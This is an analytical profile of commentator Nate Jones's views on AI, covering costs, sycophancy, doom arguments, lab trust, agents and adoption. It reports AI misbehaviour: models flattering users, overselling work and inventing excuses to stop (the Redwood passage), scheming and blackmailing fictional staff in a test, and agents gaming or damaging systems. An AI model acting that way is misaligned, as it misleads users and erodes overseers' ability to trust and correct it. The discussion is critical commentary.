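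Jones estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability was falling about tenfold a year, so a company that pays for the best model is paying for a lead that lasts months. For most work, a cheaper model will do. He also interpreted each supplier's strategy in light of its existing business, as a product manager would when assessing competitors. He thought Google was defending its search revenue and Microsoft wanted to sell more of its cloud service, Azure.

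Jones changed his mind about prompting. A year and a half earlier, he had expected writing good prompts to stop being an advantage, either because everyone would learn how or because models would get better at interpreting what people meant. Neither had happened, and he now thought the skill was harder to learn than he had assumed.

He soon came to think that wording alone was not enough. On 22 May 2026 he told readers of Nate's Newsletter that when AI writes a poor draft from a messy folder, the prompt is "almost never the problem". He recommended having an agent list the files, mark which are current, and find duplicates and gaps before writing anything. This is still advice about giving clear instructions, but most of the effort now goes into preparing the files rather than wording the prompt.

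### Flattery as misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. Examples range from a chatbot that flatters people to a system that resists being switched off.

In spring 2025, Nate's Newsletter (2025) published *We are missing the real AI misalignment risk* directly after *ChatGPT Doesn't Think You're God Anymore, and That's Good*. OpenAI had just withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT praise its users' ideas excessively. Fortune (2025), reporting on the episode, quoted Stanford research that classifies such flattery, or sycophancy, as a form of misalignment. The order of the posts suggests that Jones had something similar in mind.

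He made a similar argument a little later, in a video transcribed as Learning Library's *Reinforcement Learning Breeds LLM Sycophancy*. The transcript doesn't name the speaker, but he mentions his Substack and his followers on YouTube and TikTok, and is presumably Jones. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding the answers they want. He says that they reward helpfulness, but that a model has no clear line between helping people and agreeing with them, so it never develops convictions. He said he could talk any model he had used out of its position in one or two prompts. He concludes that a model's agreement is worthless as evidence, and that people should deliberately ask for objections.

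The practical advice is sound. Strangers had sent him hundreds of chats and emails, often offering a model's approval as proof that a business plan was good. His technical explanation is too broad, though, because developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward disagreement, so the fault lies in what they choose to reward. He also gives the example of a model that learns from bad data that Berlin is the capital of France, but this is a factual error and need not involve misalignment.

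Evidence from 2026 supports his attention to everyday failures. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes models overselling their work and inventing nonsensical excuses for stopping before they finish a task. The account is based mostly on one person's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on difficult tasks. Still, these failures are worse than flattery, because a user can discount praise but may not notice a false report that the work is done.

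When a viewer asked about sycophancy in July 2026, Jones put the responsibility on the user. He told CXOTalk that he had seen leaders delegate everything to AI and that the business usually suffered within three or four months.

### The argument against doom

Jones published *Will AI Really Doom Us? 3 Hard Facts That Say 'Don't Panic'* in July 2025. A video from the same week, transcribed as Learning Library's *Calming the AI Doom Narrative*, probably makes the same case. He made it for friends who had asked him whether their children would grow up. He argued against "p(doom)", the probability people assign to AI destroying humanity, and against scenarios in which AI improves very fast and then decides to wipe people out.

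His main argument has three premises:

- An AI system could only do this if it had lasting goals of its own, long-range plans and a useful memory.
- Models were making little progress towards these. OpenAI's new agent mode worked for minutes and Anthropic's Claude Code for an hour or two, occasionally three or four, always on a narrow task that a person had started.
- When models had suddenly become good at something, such as translation, there had been early signs of it for years, and he saw no such signs of independent goals.

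He concluded that the present trend was not leading to extinction, and that people should work on risks they could already see. He wanted schools to change how they teach, and families to agree on safe words so that a grandfather could check whether someone who sounded like a relative and asked for money really was one.

The second premise has held up poorly. Forecasters often measure progress by a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In mid-January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast this measure for software tasks, and by early March the forecast already looked too low. Jones's later statements also count against the premise. In May 2026 he described agents that work for hours on one request, editing files and testing code. By July he was telling people to pick a job that would take them between two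 days and a week and ask a leading model to do it in one go.

AI systems can work for longer without having goals of their own, so the first premise still holds. People still start most of these tasks. But Jones had treated weak planning as a reason not to worry, and he can no longer rely on that argument.

He also argued from AI's poor performance at work, noting that agent mode could not reliably handle spreadsheets and putting models at "1 or 2%" of good economic work. Anthropic had let Claude run a vending machine, which it did badly, and Jones laughed when the company still suggested that AI managers were coming. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* answers this type of argument, though it doesn't discuss Jones. It argues that developers reward a model for certain behaviour during training, and that some kinds of bad work are a sign that the model has learned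 to pursue the wrong thing. On that view, a shopkeeper that fails in strange ways is a reason to look harder at its training. Jones's view of AI's abilities also changed, and a year later he said he would happily give AI more than half the problems that a person in a large company faces.

His comparison with other technologies is weaker still. He said people accept some risk from nuclear power, DNA research and aeroplanes, so he did not see why language models should be different. He anticipated the objection that aeroplanes don't threaten the species, and replied that they had led to a 20-year war after 2001. But extinction, unlike a war, would leave no one alive to learn from it. Governments also license and inspect nuclear power closely, so that example supports regulating AI more than it supports worrying less about it.

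He gets some details wrong. According to the transcript, he credited Google with Trainium, an Amazon chip, which is odd for a former Amazon employee. He also said that language models could do every part of an X-ray technician's job. He probably meant a radiologist's, since a technician has to position the patient.

### Which labs to trust

The following week, Jones argued in the free part of his *AI Lab Trust Report 2025* that a company buying AI is buying a promise, because it can't inspect the intelligence beforehand as it could ordinary software. He concluded that buyers need to know how each lab's claims usually compare with what it delivers. The written scorecard is for subscribers, but he gave his verdicts in the video, Learning Library's *The Trust Gap in AI*.

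| Lab | What he trusts | What he doubts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models already in use | Claims about unreleased models |
| Google | Measurements and technical claims | Its interfaces |
| Anthropic | Its research papers | Its optimism about what comes next |
| Meta | Its ability to spend its way back | Its demonstrations |
| xAI | Very little | Benchmark scores, because it discloses so little |

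His main example was OpenAI's announcement that weekend of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An unreleased model had solved five of the six problems. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy their own results, but OpenAI did not wait. It also had not used the official marking guide. Jones relied on the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that the conditions of a test affect its result and that OpenAI had not explained its conditions.

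Jones was fair to both sides, calling the result "a big deal" while still wanting to know how OpenAI had achieved it. He made one error in his technical explanation, describing "mixture of experts" as several models helping one another with a test. It is a design in which a single model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text.

He then argued that AI experts overestimate their models in every field except code, the one they know themselves, and quoted a mathematician who did not expect to lose his job soon. Mathematics turned out to be a poor example, since by mid-2026 Planned Obsolescence was reporting that AI had proved dozens of theorems.

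Later in 2025, an outside panel graded the labs on safety for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Fortune (2025) reported grades of C+ or C for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Ds for xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies. Jones also had least confidence in xAI, but he was mostly judging whether a product would do what its maker claimed. His assessment is useful to buyers, though a lab could do well on it and still be dangerous. No company scored above a D for its plans to control superintelligence, a subject his video barely touches.

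### Scheming models and clear instructions

By March 2026 Jones was taking misbehaviour by AI models more seriously. In the notes for his podcast episode *Claude Blackmailed Its Developers. Here's Why the System Hasn't Collapsed Yet*, he says that leading models "scheme", or pursue hidden aims, even after training meant to stop them. The title omits that the blackmail took place in an artificial test with fictional staff.

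Eight months earlier he had seen no early signs of independent goals. He now accepted that the risks were growing, but argued that the wider system was more resilient than the headlines suggested. He said competition between labs had produced four unplanned safety effects. The same episode has a chapter on how the race leads labs to cut corners, so he treats competition as both a danger and a protection. How reassuring this is depends on which effect is larger.

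Jones thought the largest neglected weakness was the gap between what people tell an agent to do and what they mean. His remedy is "intent engineering", which means telling the agent which values and limits apply, what failure would look like, and when to stop and ask a person. If a manager told an agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, for instance, the agent could close them all without replying. A better instruction would count a complaint as closed only when the customer has a reply, and would require approval for refunds above a certain sum.

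Product managers will recognise this, because they write much the same things for engineers before a team builds a feature. It is good practice, and it deals with agents that follow a bad instruction too literally. It does much less about scheming, in which a model works against a clear instruction. Jones discusses both problems in one episode, but his remedy is for the first, which users can fix.

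### Faster work and the harness

In a post on 25 May 2026, Jones wrote, "Agents make work happen faster. They don't make it safer at the same rate." He had interviewed Emma, who leads data infrastructure engineering at OpenAI, and he retold two incidents in Nate's Newsletter. In one, an agent carrying out a user's routine request brought down a Kafka cluster, a group of machines that passes data between other systems. In the other, a user started a data export and went to bed. When the export got stuck, an agent searched several internal systems, found a small bug and had the job finished by morning.

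The agent's freedom to explore caused the damage in the first case and saved a night's work in the second. Jones proposed testing agents before giving them more independence and setting different rules for different kinds of action. Two anecdotes from one company can't establish how often agents break things, but they support his point that the team running shared systems bears the burden when every other team speeds up.

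These controls are part of what he calls the harness. He explained it most fully on CXOTalk in July 2026, where one of his examples was a sales team writing to possible customers. A harness for that team might give the model the customer records, a memory of earlier contact and a saved procedure for drafting the email. The model could write the email but not send it, and a salesperson would check the draft. The company could then replace the model and keep everything else.

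Jones regards the harness as the company's intellectual property because it contains knowledge of the business that competitors don't have. For the same reason, he doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic will take over every industry. But both labs now send engineers to build these systems inside their customers' businesses, so they may gain access to some of that knowledge.

He has also given advice that seems to conflict with this. In spring 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he told builders that they would soon be able to delete long instructions and built-in knowledge of their field, because a stronger model would not need them. The two positions are compatible if a company deletes what the model can work out for itself and keeps its private records, permissions and checks, though it is difficult to decide what belongs in each group.

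### Trials and the 20/80 estimate

"AI pilots fail because they're pilots," Jones told Krigsman in the same July conversation. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before committing itself. He argued that calling a project a pilot leads managers to give it less money and a less important goal, so they learn little from it even when it works. He advised them to choose a project that matters to the business, with a process people already understand and inputs they can name.

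This explains some failures, but a small trial also limits the damage if the company is wrong, and an agent's mistakes do more harm in an important process. Jones does not reject trials completely. In CXOTalk's *Why AI Pilots Fail*, a write-up of the interview, he says that abandoning one is a failure only if the company learns nothing. His advice from May suggests a compromise in which a company picks important work but gives the agent more freedom in stages.

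Jones estimated that adoption is "about 20% a technology problem and 80% a people problem". By people he mainly meant executives who don't use AI, middle managers who don't support it, and employees who fear for their jobs. Krigsman objected that this was the familiar story of every technology project, and that technologists would rather talk about models. Jones replied that he wished he could say otherwise, but repeated model releases had not changed how people behaved in these businesses.

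The numbers in his estimate are best read as meaning "mostly". He introduced it with "what I find" and gave no count of projects or rule for sorting the causes. They would be hard to sort, since he named data as the most common technical obstacle, but data is often in a mess because nobody was responsible for it. He had also used the same proportions that spring to describe successful agents as "80% plumbing and 20% model".

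Krigsman mentioned a more technical view from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who had recently told CXOTalk that he could predict a company's success with AI from its technology stack, the set of systems it runs on. Jones agreed, partly because he thinks the stack reflects the talent of the technical team. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would make almost any technical fault a people problem. The balance between people and technology must also vary with the work, which a single ratio hides. People can catch an AI system's mistakes more easily where they can check its answers, so technology should be a larger share of the problem in open-ended work. Jones also has an interest here, because he is paid to advise executives on these difficulties.

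He was most direct about jobs. He tells executives to assure staff that the company is adopting AI to make them more productive, not to replace them, and he told CXOTalk's audience that such assurances are true. But he also said some leaders had told him they wanted to cut staff. He warned those leaders that employees would sense this, keep what they knew to themselves and quietly sabotage the project. Such resistance would be reasonable for a worker at one of those companies, and calling it a people problem wrongly blames the workers.
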